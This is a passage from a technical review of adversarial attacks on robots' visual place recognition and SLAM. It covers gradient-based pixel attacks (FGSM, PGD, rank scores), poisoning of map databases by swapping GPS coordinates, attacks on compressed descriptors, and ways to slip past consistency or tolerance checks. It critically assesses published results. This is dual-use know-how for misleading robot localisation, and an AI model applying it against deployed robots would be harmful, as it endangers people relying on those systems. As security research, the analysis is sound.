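Malone and colleagues illustrate their attacks with altered photographs, but in the experiment they changed the descriptors instead, for simplicity. A block of numbers in a descriptor does not correspond to a patch in the image. The network combines information from the whole image, so a poster in front of the camera can change numbers throughout the descriptor. The nearly equal results for the scattered and block versions therefore do not show how scattered pixel noise compares with a poster.

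Changing the descriptor also requires access to the data passed from the neural network to the search. An attacker with that much control could perhaps overwrite the position estimate directly, making the descriptor attack pointless. The attack makes more sense if the robot sends its descriptors to another computer for matching and the attacker can alter them in transit. According to the survey *When Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Meets Wireless Communications* (2026), exchanging localisation and map data with other robots or remote servers gives attackers more points of entry.

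Malone and colleagues limited the attacks in their main experiment to half of the descriptor because they assumed that an attacker wants to stay hidden and that a complete change would be easier to detect. This is reasonable for flat or random values, which resemble no real place when they fill the whole descriptor. It is less convincing for values copied from an earlier query. A full copy matches the wrong place as closely as an unaltered query matches its own place, with a similarity of 0.8 in the example. If only half is copied, the best similarity is 0.5, which a simple limit on match quality might catch. The attacker may therefore be safer replaying an old descriptor in full, and the robot would then have to notice that its position had jumped.

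Copying a whole descriptor from the database is riskier for the attacker, since the descriptor of a real camera image would never match a stored one exactly. The partial reference-based attack has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a robot could check whether hundreds of numbers in the query are identical to those in one stored descriptor. The attacker could avoid this check by changing each copied number slightly.

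### When the database can be changed

Malone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the reference database would have good reason to attack it directly, but they rule this out by assuming the database is stored read-only.

The assumption suits teach-and-repeat navigation, where the database stays fixed after the teaching phase, but not SLAM, where the map keeps growing as the robot drives. Databases for long-term use may also need updates. *A Hyperdimensional One Place Signature to Represent Them All* describes as an advantage that a robot can add new descriptors to the stored ones whenever it revisits a place.

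Sharing a map creates a further risk because other robots or people can write to it. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) lists false map data from malicious robots as a threat that can ruin a jointly built map. Some mapping systems reject loop closures that contradict one another, which works well against accidental aliasing. But according to *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), these systems were not built to withstand an attacker who poses as several robots and makes their false data agree. In the defence it proposes, each drone compares the map data it receives with what its own sensors detect.

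No study appears to have measured the localisation errors caused by poisoning a VPR system's reference database. Research on vehicle vision discusses "data poisoning", but in the sense of tampering with a model's training data, as in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The closest experiment comes from augmented reality, where phones or headsets recognise a place to display virtual objects there. In *That Doesn't Go There*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked Mapillary, a street-image map that anyone can contribute to. They took photo sequences at different outdoor locations, swapped their GPS coordinates and uploaded them through the normal channel. Mapillary had given permission and confined the test to private accounts. It accepted all 15 sequences with false coordinates, checking for undesirable content but not whether the images matched the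 claimed location.

Slocum and colleagues then built a small viewer with Mapillary's open-source software to show the effect on a user. After they swapped a grass field with a site that had an underground gas pipe, the viewer displayed a sign saying it was safe to dig next to the pipe.

The attackers did not need to break into a server, so making the stored files read-only for outsiders would not have stopped them. They also did not need to fake any images. *Verifiable Access Control for Augmented Reality Localization and Mapping* (2022) assumes that attackers can falsify GPS data but not images, because convincing fake images would cost too much. Even under that assumption, attackers can swap the coordinates of genuine photographs.

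The same swap in a robot's reference database would leave every descriptor intact and change only the positions attached to them. The robot would recognise the place correctly but report the wrong position on every visit, without further action by the attacker. A detector that examines only the query would miss the attack because the query would be unaltered.

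## Attacks that alter pixels slightly using the model's gradients

An attacker who can alter the camera images but not the descriptor can only change the descriptor through the network that computes it. When developers train a network, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss. It can also calculate this for each colour value in an image. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per colour value. A positive number means that increasing the value raises the loss, and a negative number means that decreasing it does.

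### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, J the loss, ∇J(x) its gradient with respect to the image, and ε the perturbation budget. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every colour value moves up or down by ε.

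Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the number of inputs. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n colour values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. For a 320 by 320 pixel image, with 307,200 colour values and weights of equal size, the attack changes the sum by about 550 times as much as noise typically does. Flat and random numbers did little harm in a descriptor for a similar reason.

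Goodfellow and colleagues showed that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, gave a photograph a different label after they altered its pixels by about 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss only near the current image. After a step, the loss may respond differently, and some of the colour values may now be moving the wrong way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore favoured a repeated form called projected gradient descent (PGD):

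xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

The attack takes a step of size α, recalculates the gradient at the new image, and steps again. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 4/255, a value that started at 120 and has reached 125 goes back to 124.

A repeated gradient search can get stuck at an altered image that no small step makes harder for the network, even when a harder one exists within the limit on pixel changes. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the finding may not carry over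 to place recognition.

In *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari attack systems that locate photographs worldwide by comparing them with a database. Distant places can share architecture or vegetation, and they argue that PGD aimed directly at one false location can get stuck among such lookalikes. Their attack moves the estimate through a series of intermediate locations, following several routes at once and keeping the most promising. They report that it clearly beats PGD, especially at very small perturbation budgets. This casts doubt on the earlier finding, but the two may be compatible, since moving the estimate to one chosen place is harder than moving it to any wrong one.

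### What to maximise when there are no classes

FGSM and PGD can increase any quantity that has a nonzero gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker on a retrieval system has to choose one. The rank of the correct image is unsuitable because it is a whole number that a tiny change to the attacked image usually doesn't affect, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Researchers attacked image search this way before anyone applied the method to robots. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) computed a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They optimized one version to reverse the order of near and far images and another to disrupt the whole ranking. On photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris, the pattern cut standard measures of search accuracy by at least half.

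In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) altered a photograph of a flower until its descriptor matched that of a tower, so that a user could search for the tower without showing it to the search engine. On a robot, the same method would be a targeted attack that makes the descriptor of a camera image match that of a stored place chosen by the attacker. Tolias and colleagues also found that most of the perturbation lies in the image's finest detail, which different programs for shrinking images treat differently. An attack on a full-size camera image can therefore fail once the robot shrinks it. They made their attack less sensitive to the shrinking method by blurring the image during the optimisation.

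Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) gave the general method in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*. They write the desired order as a set of inequalities, such as "this image is closer to the query than that one", and minimise the total amount by which the inequalities fail. On handwritten digits, altering the query by up to 0.01 of the brightness range moved a randomly chosen stored image only from the middle of the ranking to 45% of the way down. A change of up to 0.3 moved it to 6%. Digit images have 784 values, about 400 times fewer than a typical VPR input. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, this should make them harder to attack, though the networks also differed.

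Zhou and colleagues consider attacks on classifiers incompatible with ranking. Niccoli and colleagues disagree, at least for a fixed database. They point out that each stored descriptor can serve as the weights of its own class, so the search picks the class with the highest score. This equivalence is correct, and they use it to pull a query towards one chosen entry. It is less helpful for a non-targeted attack on VPR, where several neighbouring images count as right, because lowering the score of only one may just move the match to the next image along the route.

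### The triplet loss and the rank score

Malone and colleagues used a loss of the triplet kind for their FGSM attack. In its usual form, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, m + d(q, p) − d(q, n)),

where q is the query, p a stored image of the same place, n a stored image from elsewhere, d the distance between descriptors and m a margin. In the office with four stored images, the query was 0.379 from the corridor, its true place, and 0.681 from the kitchen. With a margin of 0.1, the expression comes to 0.1 + 0.379 − 0.681 = −0.202, so the loss is zero. It stays at zero under any small change to the image. The gradient is therefore also zero, and FGSM leaves the image exactly as it was.

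Kira and colleagues avoid this by dropping the maximum. Their rank score is

s = m + (distance to the nearest right image) − (distance to the nearest wrong image),

with a margin of 0.1. For the office query the score is −0.202, and it has a usable gradient. The wrong image comes first once the score exceeds 0.1. Had they kept the maximum, as they note, the attack would have spared precisely the queries that the model matches most confidently.

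The rank score also uses the nearest correct image, so the attacker has to move the query away from all the correct images. To save computation, the score considers only the five wrong images that were closest before the attack. Kira and colleagues check success against the full database, so a match to a wrong image outside those five still counts.

The table shows one FGSM step, with a budget of 1/255, for four colour values in the office query. The gradients are invented. Each gradient is how much the score would rise if that value went from black to full brightness and the score kept changing at the same rate.

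| Colour value | Gradient | New value | Rise in score, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.0005 | 121 | 1.96 |
| 87 | −0.0002 | 86 | 0.78 |
| 200 | +0.0001 | 201 | 0.39 |
| 33 | −0.0004 | 32 | 1.57 |

Together the four changes raise the score by 4.7 millionths. If the other colour values have gradients of similar size, changing all 307,200 values raises the score by 0.36, from −0.202 to about 0.16. The kitchen is then closer than the corridor, and the robot reports 20 metres instead of 10. Moving each value up or down by one step at random would typically change the score by less than 0.001.

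The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole step, which is never quite true of a deep network. In rank-PGD, Kira and colleagues' repeated attack, the step size is twice the budget divided by the number of steps. With 20 steps and a budget of 1/255, each step is a tenth of a brightness level. If the gradient for the third value turned negative after five steps, the attack could lower that value from 200.5 to below 200. Rank-PGD returns the highest-scoring image it found, which may not be the last one.

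Kira and colleagues can change pixel values by fractions of a brightness level because they alter the network's input after the image has been resized and converted. An attacker who edits an 8-bit image file under the same budget can only change a value by one whole level or leave it unchanged.

Both objectives require stored descriptors and the robot's true position. An attacker who has only the model could use an objective that Tolias and colleagues describe, which reduces the similarity between the descriptors of the altered and original images. FGSM can't start from the original image with this objective either, because the image's similarity to itself is at its maximum, where the gradient is zero. The attacker first has to add a little random noise and then take at least one step from there.

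### The transfer test on RobotCar

Malone and colleagues tested FGSM on Oxford RobotCar, separately from their main experiment. The queries were 3,876 images from an overcast drive, and the reference database held one sunny-day image for each query. They computed every attack on MixVPR, then gave the same altered images to AP-GeM, NetVLAD and SALAD. The attack was therefore white-box for MixVPR and a transfer attack for the other three.

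The right and wrong images for the loss were chosen using the true positions, to measure the largest effect the attack could have. An attacker who has to rely on the system's first estimate instead could even end up correcting a wrong match.

The paper does not give the perturbation budget. It describes the changes as subtle and shows an example in which the altered photograph looks much like the original.

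| Model | Images | Recall@1 | Mean error | Median error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | original | 86.2% | 2.86 m | 1.0 m | 2,993 m |
| MixVPR | attacked | 24.5% | 353.5 m | 8.0 m | 3,742 m |
| AP-GeM | original | 71.1% | 50.8 m | 1.0 m | 3,172 m |
| AP-GeM | attacked | 60.2% | 118.0 m | 2.0 m | 3,172 m |
| NetVLAD | original | 68.0% | 103.6 m | 1.0 m | 3,584 m |
| NetVLAD | attacked | 45.6% | 338.6 m | 3.0 m | 3,758 m |
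| SALAD | original | 84.8% | 1.80 m | 1.0 m | 1,793 m |
| SALAD | attacked | 67.9% | 2.43 m | 1.0 m | 315 m |

MixVPR lost 61.7 points of Recall@1, with both small and very large errors. The median error was 8 metres and only 24.5% of the matches were within 3 metres, so about a quarter of the queries were off by 3 to 8 metres. Errors above the median must have averaged about 700 metres. A loss that pushes the query away from only one correct image could explain the small errors, because neighbouring images would still match well.

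SALAD's maximum error fell from 1,793 to 315 metres under the attack, but its mean error rose. Before the attack, the query with the largest error accounted for a quarter of the sum of all 3,876 errors. It was matched to a place almost two kilometres away, perhaps by a narrow margin, and nearly any change to its descriptor could have put a closer place first. The share of matches outside the 3-metre tolerance rose by 16.9 percentage points, or about 655 queries. If those queries account for the rest of the change in the mean, their errors grew by only about 6 metres each. The attack did not make SALAD meaningfully safer, because it removed one very large error, and possibly a few others, while adding hundreds of small ones.

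Malone and colleagues conclude that FGSM may transfer less well between VPR models than between classifiers. The losses in Recall@1 only partly support this. NetVLAD lost 22.4 points, a little over a third of MixVPR's loss. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, a classifier misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images computed from its own gradients and a little under half that share, 40.9%, of those computed from another network's. The comparison is loose because the other network had been trained on attacked images, but transfer between classifiers was also far from complete.

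The transfer to NetVLAD looks even worse when measured in metres. NetVLAD's mean error under attack was 338.6 metres, almost as high as MixVPR's, although its error was already much higher before the attack. The attacker's use of the wrong model would have done little to protect a robot running NetVLAD.

SALAD lost 16.9 points and AP-GeM only 10.9, although AP-GeM is closer in design to MixVPR. AP-GeM and MixVPR are both convolutional networks, which process an image by applying small filters across it, while SALAD uses the transformer DINOv2, which is built quite differently. Similarity of design therefore does not explain which models lost the most, and one source model and three targets are too few to show what does.

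### White-box attacks at 1/255

Kira and colleagues report a much more severe result. They attacked the released versions of SuperVLAD and BoQ with 20 steps of rank-PGD and a budget of 1/255, the smallest they tried. The table gives Recall@1 on the original images of the four test sets.

| Test set | Content | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLS | streets in six cities | 68.9% | 74.5% |
| Pitts30k | streets in Pittsburgh | 92.3% | 93.7% |
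| SPED | fixed outdoor cameras | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Nordland | railway in four seasons | 85.7% | 90.7% |

Under attack, SuperVLAD's Recall@1 was 0.0% on all four datasets, and BoQ's was at most 0.2%. Both scored 0.0% at every larger budget. Because the attack is slow, Kira and colleagues ran it on 1,000 evenly spaced queries from each of the three larger datasets and on all 607 from SPED, so a Recall@1 of 0.2% means the model still matched one or two queries correctly.

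On the street images, a match counts as correct within 25 metres, so the attack had to move the estimate further than that to succeed. The attack also worked on SPED, whose database has only 607 images and one correct match per query, so it does not depend on a huge choice of wrong places. SuperVLAD's descriptor for an image normally depends on the other images in the same batch. Kira and colleagues therefore encoded every image on its own, as a robot processing one camera image at a time would, so that an attack could not succeed merely because of what else was in the batch.

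### Why one model kept 68% and others kept nothing

SALAD, SuperVLAD and BoQ all build on DINOv2, and the attacks on all three were small. The different outcomes probably come more from the attacks than from the models.

The attacker's access to the model's gradients is the best-supported reason. In the RobotCar test, all four models were tested with the same images, attack method and budget, but the model whose gradients the attacker had used lost three to six times as many points as the others. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in classifiers they had trained to resist attack. Their model for small photographs classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks and 64% under attacks transferred from other models.

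But access alone cannot explain this, because MixVPR still kept 24.5% under a white-box attack. The attacker took one step against MixVPR and 20 against SuperVLAD and BoQ. A single step relies on one gradient, which may become inaccurate before the step is finished, especially if the perturbation budget is large.

The attack's objective may matter as much. If Malone and colleagues kept the maximum with zero in the triplet loss, and some of the wrong images they chose were far from the query, the gradient for those queries was zero and the attack had no effect. They do not describe these choices, so MixVPR may have matched some queries correctly only because the attack had no effect on them. The rank score avoids this zero-gradient problem, and an attack that uses it cannot succeed by matching the query to another image of the right place.

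Neither study changed these factors one at a time, on one model and with one stated budget, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The budget on RobotCar is also unknown. If it was larger than 1/255, which is quite possible, the steps and the objective must matter even more than the raw figures suggest.

### Stronger transfer attacks

*VPR-Cloak* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger transfer attack than a single step of FGSM, designed to protect people whose photographs on social media could reveal their movements. A trained network adds a perturbation to each photograph before the owner posts it. It concentrates the changes on regions that matter for recognising the place, and on fine detail that people hardly notice.

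VPR-Cloak was tested with a budget of 8/255 on several current models, including SALAD, and compared with ANDA, an earlier general-purpose transfer attack. The table gives SALAD's loss of Recall@1, using the stronger of two versions of VPR-Cloak for each test set. These versions appear to be computed against two other place-recognition models, CricaVPR and SelaVPR.

| Test set | Loss with ANDA | Loss with VPR-Cloak |
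|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 16.5 | 37.5 |
| MSLS | 31.0 | 49.4 |
| MSLS Challenge | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| Nordland | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Even the smallest of these losses for VPR-Cloak, on Pitts30k, is more than twice the 16.9 points that SALAD lost on RobotCar. On Nordland, SALAD's Recall@1 on original images was 76.0% in the comparison published with the model. If Dong and colleagues used the same version of the test, SALAD kept only about 7%. So withholding the model's weights offers much less protection than the RobotCar test suggests, at least against an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. The average change was smaller, between about 2 and 4 levels depending on the test set.

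Attacks may transfer more easily between models that share a large component. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes attacks on a general-purpose vision network that disrupt many applications built on it, including image retrieval. An attacker who knew only that a robot's model was based on DINOv2 could try to attack DINOv2 itself. Developers usually retrain part of DINOv2 for place recognition, which should weaken the attack, though perhaps not by much.

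This evidence includes no strong transfer attacks on SuperVLAD or BoQ, and no transfer attacks at 1/255. Kira and colleagues did not run transfer attacks against the more resistant models they later trained. Neither they nor Dong and colleagues report errors in metres, so it is unknown how far beyond the tolerance the wrong estimates were.

### Attacking a moving robot

All these tests used recorded images, but someone attacking a live robot would have to keep up with its camera. According to Kira and colleagues, a 20-step attack on all 27,592 Nordland queries takes about 6.6 hours, or 0.86 seconds per image. The robot on the Office and Campus routes took an image every 0.1 seconds, so an attacker with similar hardware could alter only about one image in nine this way. FGSM needs one gradient instead of 20, so it would take roughly 0.04 seconds per image if the time is proportional to the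 number of steps. A trained network like VPR-Cloak can also be fast, and Dong and colleagues report a fifteenfold speed-up over earlier methods. Li and colleagues' universal pattern requires no calculation during the drive.

Misleading a robot over many frames is also difficult, because most of these attacks are non-targeted and treat each image separately. Successive images may therefore match places scattered across the map, and a system that combines matches over time, such as MixTaR, could average out or ignore many of these false matches. To mislead it steadily, the attacker would need a targeted attack whose false place moves along the route at the robot's speed. Tolias and colleagues' objective could in principle produce one, with a new target image for every frame, but the attack would have to succeed on nearly every frame within the same limit of a tenth of a second.

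## Attacks on compressed descriptors

Full descriptors need a lot of memory when the database is large. *Deep Visual Geo-localization Benchmark* (Berton, Mereu and colleagues, 2022) calculates that descriptors of 65,536 numbers each for about 1.05 million images of San Francisco need 256 gigabytes, all of which must be kept in RAM for a fast search. Drones and mobile robots have far less RAM, so *TeTRA-VPR* (Grainge, Milford and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact network with a binary output layer. Compression also speeds up the search. *SelaVPR++* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 512-bit codes to find candidates and full descriptors to choose among them. On Pitts30k, this was more than 60 times as fast as searching directly with 4,096 numbers per image.

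Product quantisation, a widely used compression method, replaces a descriptor with a few whole numbers. In one of Berton and colleagues' tests, combining it with an index that limits the search to part of the database reduced memory and search time by 98.5% and lowered Recall@1 from 45.4% to 41.4%.

### How product quantisation works

Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011), in *Product quantization for nearest neighbor search*, cut each descriptor into pieces of equal length. For each piece they build a codebook, a numbered list of typical values called centres. A clustering algorithm finds the centres by grouping the corresponding pieces of many training descriptors and averaging each group. For each piece, the system stores only the number of the nearest centre.

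A common choice is eight pieces with 256 centres each. The index of each centre fits in one byte, so the whole code takes eight bytes, or 64 bits. A descriptor of 4,096 four-byte numbers takes 16,384 bytes, which is 2,048 times as much. The eight codebooks hold only 2,048 centres in total, but these can form 2⁶⁴ different codes.

The system can compare a query with these codes in two ways. In a symmetric comparison, it compresses the query and uses a precomputed table to add up the squared distances between the query's centres and the stored ones. In an asymmetric comparison, it leaves the query uncompressed, calculates the distance from each of its pieces to all 256 centres once, and adds up eight of these values for every stored image. Jégou and colleagues recommend the asymmetric comparison in most cases because it is more accurate and takes a similar amount of computation.

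### A shift across a boundary

Suppose a descriptor has four numbers, cut into two halves, and each codebook has two centres.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Second half | (0.60, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.60) |

The corridor has the code 1-1 and the kitchen 2-2. A robot in the corridor has the query (0.52, 0.50, 0.60, 0.30). The query's first half is 0.269 from centre 1 and 0.297 from centre 2, so its code is 1-1, which matches the corridor's. An attacker who lowers the first number from 0.52 to 0.48 swaps the two distances, which changes the code to 2-1.

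| Comparison | Query | Distance to corridor | Distance to kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | original | 0.000 | 0.707 |
| Symmetric | shifted | 0.566 | 0.424 |
| Asymmetric | original | 0.269 | 0.518 |
| Asymmetric | shifted | 0.297 | 0.502 |

A shift of 0.04 makes the kitchen the best match in the symmetric comparison, because the system treats the query as if it had moved all the way from one centre to the other. In the asymmetric comparison, the distances barely change and the corridor remains the best match. Symmetric comparison also has an advantage for the robot, because a shift that does not cross the boundary has no effect.

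### Softening the choice of centre

The same property is an obstacle for an attacker who relies on gradients. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the code, so the gradient of the code with respect to the pixels is zero nearly everywhere. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, avoid this by giving every centre a probability instead of choosing one. For a piece f of the descriptor and centres c₁ to c_K, the probability of centre k is

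pₖ = exp(τ f·cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τ f·cⱼ),

where f·cₖ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The constant τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best centre, and Li and Shang use 10. In the example, centre 1 has a probability of 52% for the original first half and 48% after the shift. The probability changes smoothly in between, so the attacker can follow its gradient back through the network to the pixels. The attacker needs to know both the network and the codebooks, which makes this a white-box attack.

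The method closely follows Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, who attacked general image search. Both papers use two objectives. The simpler one lowers the probability of the centre that the original query would get. Its weakness is that the piece may move to a neighbouring centre that is almost the same, which hardly affects the match. The other objective changes the whole distribution. With p for the original probabilities and p̂ for those of the attacked image, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy

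−Σₖ pₖ log p̂ₖ.

Suppose three centres have original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One attack changes them to 20%, 70% and 10%, and another changes them to 20%, 10% and 70%. The first objective is the same for both attacks, since both reduce the top centre's probability to 20%. The cross-entropy is 1.30 for the first attack and 1.69 for the second, so the second objective favours pushing the piece towards the centre that was originally least likely.

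Both objectives appear to have the wrong sign in Li and Shang's paper. They write that the attack minimises the cross-entropy and that this maximises the divergence between the two distributions. But the divergence is the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the original image, so minimising one also minimises the other and brings the distributions together. Minimising their version of the simpler objective would likewise make the original centre more probable. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" throughout would not fix this, because their full formula also has a term that decreases as the descriptor moves away from the original, which is correct for minimisation. Feng and colleagues print both objectives correctly, so the error is probably in the write-up rather than the experiments.

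Even with the right sign, the second objective has a zero gradient at the original image, like one that Tolias and colleagues describe, so the attack needs some initial disturbance. Li and Shang's attack network, LPQN, could provide this disturbance through the small adjustable offset it adds to each piece of the descriptor.

### Results on street images

Li and Shang tested three older convolutional networks on images of Pittsburgh and Tokyo, with codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits. Their attack ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives Recall@1 with a 25-metre tolerance for one of the networks, ResNet-18, on Pittsburgh250k.

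| Attack | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| FGSM | 64.8% | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Universal pattern | 57.8% | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| PGD | 51.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Lower the original centre's probability | 43.1% | 53.2% | 60.5% |
| Change the whole distribution | 39.6% | 49.8% | 57.2% |
| Both objectives | 36.9% | 47.1% | 54.8% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which doesn't match its text. In the text, 36.9% is the result for 32 bits, but the table lists it under 16. The relative losses for the three code lengths are 68%, 60% and 52% in the text, but 55%, 45% and 37% when calculated from the table's figures for ResNet-18. By the table's figures, none of the three networks loses as much as 68% on either set of images.

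The results without an attack are also surprisingly good. The best ResNet-18 system of Berton and colleagues, with descriptors of 4,096 uncompressed numbers, reached 87.9% on Pittsburgh250k and 72.2% on Tokyo 24/7. Li and Shang report 87.5% and 82.2% with eight-byte descriptors. Better training could explain the higher Tokyo 24/7 score, but Li and Shang do not describe how they trained their networks.

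### How strong the attack is

An attacker with full knowledge of the network and a budget of 8/255 should be able to do more damage than this. With a budget of 1/255, Kira and colleagues reduced the Recall@1 of SuperVLAD and BoQ to at most 0.2%, including on Pitts30k, which also shows Pittsburgh. Those are different models with uncompressed descriptors, so the comparison is indirect. Feng and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they also attacked a compressed ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, though they took only five steps. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, their attack cut the standard score for ranking quality from 87.7% to 9.5%, about what random retrieval would give.

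The PGD baseline looks weak too. It leaves 65.4% at 64 bits, and Li and Shang don't state its budget or the loss it maximises. The paper they cite for the attack is about reconstructing medical CT scans. Beating this baseline by 11 to 14 points is therefore little evidence of how their method compares with a well-designed PGD attack.

The objectives may be part of the problem, because they push the query away from its own centres without pulling it towards any other place. The right place can then still rank first, as it does when an attacker overwrites part of a descriptor with random numbers. The rank score of Kira and colleagues avoids this weakness by including the distance to the nearest wrong image. An attacker could use this score directly against asymmetric comparison, because the distance from an uncompressed query to a stored centre already changes smoothly.

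Another odd result is that the attack grew weaker as Li and Shang enlarged the input images from 32 by 32 to 448 by 448 pixels. They suggest that larger images produce more features and so fragment the attack. But a larger image also gives the attacker more values to change under the same budget, which should help, according to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The attack may not have used the extra values well.

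Li and Shang also tested eleven place-recognition models, this time inserting the disturbance between the stage that extracts local features and the one that aggregates them. They do not mention compressing these models' descriptors. The table gives Recall@1 on Pitts30k for four of the models.

| Model | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 81.9% | 60.8% |
| MixVPR | 91.5% | 72.5% |
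| SALAD | 92.4% | 80.5% |
| A²GC | 94.6% | 85.6% |

SALAD lost 11.9 points, although the attacker could change its internal features directly. On the same test set, it lost 37.5 points to Dong and colleagues' transfer attack, which changed only pixels and had no access to SALAD. The smaller loss is better evidence that the feature attack was weak than that SALAD is robust. For the same reason, the attack is weak evidence that Li and Shang's own model, A²GC, is robust, although it lost the least of the eleven models on this test set.

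### Whether compression is to blame

Li and Shang conclude that quantisation itself causes the vulnerability, since longer codes did not remove it. They did not test this directly by attacking the same networks without compression. Other evidence suggests that the network is the source, since the models that Kira and colleagues attacked used no compression and still failed completely.

Feng and colleagues ran a basic attack that ignores the codebooks and only moves the descriptor away from its original value. With 16-bit codes from AlexNet, an early image network, this attack reduced the ranking score from 81.0% to 27.5%. Attacking the whole distribution of centres reduced it further, to 12.3%. Exploiting quantisation therefore made the attack more effective, but most of the damage did not depend on it. Asymmetric comparison was no safer. Its score fell from 81.3% to 10.2%, so the attack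 must have moved descriptors much further than the small shift in the corridor example.

Keeping the codebook secret would not help much. Feng and colleagues computed adversarial images against AlexNet's 16-bit codes, and these images reduced the score for its 36-bit codes from 84.1% to 17.0%, as low as images computed against the 36-bit codes did. Attacks transferred less well between different families of networks, where they lowered the score by an average of 24.9% of its original value.

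### Tests on a ground robot and a drone

Li and Shang also tested their attack on moving robots, which few such studies do. A ground robot drove four outdoor routes and a drone flew two, each matching ten camera frames per second against a database of 500 images. They trained the attack network on a desktop graphics card and then installed it on the robot's own computer, where it disturbed localisation once per second. They checked the position estimates against GPS. The error was smallest without an attack and largest with both objectives combined, and the attacked routes showed several visible deviations.

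At one disturbance per second, about nine in ten frames were unaltered. A particle filter like MixTaR's could probably filter out many such isolated errors, so the test is better evidence about raw VPR estimates than about a complete navigation system. The attack could have been more frequent, because it added 23 milliseconds to a process that normally takes 32, and the total of 55 fits within the 100 milliseconds between frames. It is also far faster than the 20-step attack, which takes 0.86 seconds per image. However, a robot that monitored its own processing times might notice the delay.

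The larger limitation is that the attack ran inside the robot's own pipeline, where an attacker could probably overwrite the position estimate directly. The robots also had little need for compression, since 500 full descriptors of 4,096 numbers each would take only about 8 megabytes.

### Tampering with stored codes

Compression can also make changes to the database harder to detect. A robot that has kept its reference images could check a stored descriptor by recomputing it from its image and comparing the two. If the stored descriptor is compressed, the two never match exactly, so the check must allow some difference, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance.

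*Signed but Steerable* (2026) demonstrates this for text search. In the experiment, an attacker altered the product-quantisation codes of an irrelevant document to make it rank first for a chosen query. All 60 altered codes passed the tolerance check, and the attack succeeded for 25% of the queries. A second check compared the codes instead of the descriptors decoded from them, and it caught all 60. A robot could run this check by compressing the recomputed descriptor with the original codebooks, provided the attacker cannot also alter the codebooks.

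## Attacks through objects and images placed in the scene

An attacker who cannot reach the robot's data can still change what its camera sees, for example by hanging up a poster or projecting a video onto a wall. The attacker cannot control individual pixels this way, and a change of one brightness level would be lost in printing and camera noise, so physical attacks rely on large, visible changes to part of the view. The apparent size and angle of the poster or projection change as the robot moves, and its colours depend on the light. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that differences in distance and viewing angle weaken patches, and that many earlier studies tested patches mainly on digital images.

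An object placed in the scene appears in many successive frames. A robot that drives at half a metre per second and takes ten images per second photographs a poster 100 times over 5 metres. The attacker doesn't need to compute anything during the drive, but an attack that needs a steady effect has to work from most of these viewpoints.

Nearly all the research is on SLAM systems, mainly ORB-SLAM and its successors ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3. These systems pick out corners, points that differ sharply in brightness from their surroundings, and describe the area around each with a short binary code. To recognise places, they summarise each image by the typical codes it contains and look for older images with a similar summary. This is a form of VPR that uses hand-designed features and no neural network.

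### From a false match to a distorted map

*Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical visual SLAM system into three parts. Tracking estimates the camera's position in every frame from points already on the map. Local mapping adds new points from selected images, called keyframes, and adjusts nearby keyframes and points together. Loop closing compares keyframes with older ones and adjusts the whole map when it recognises a place.

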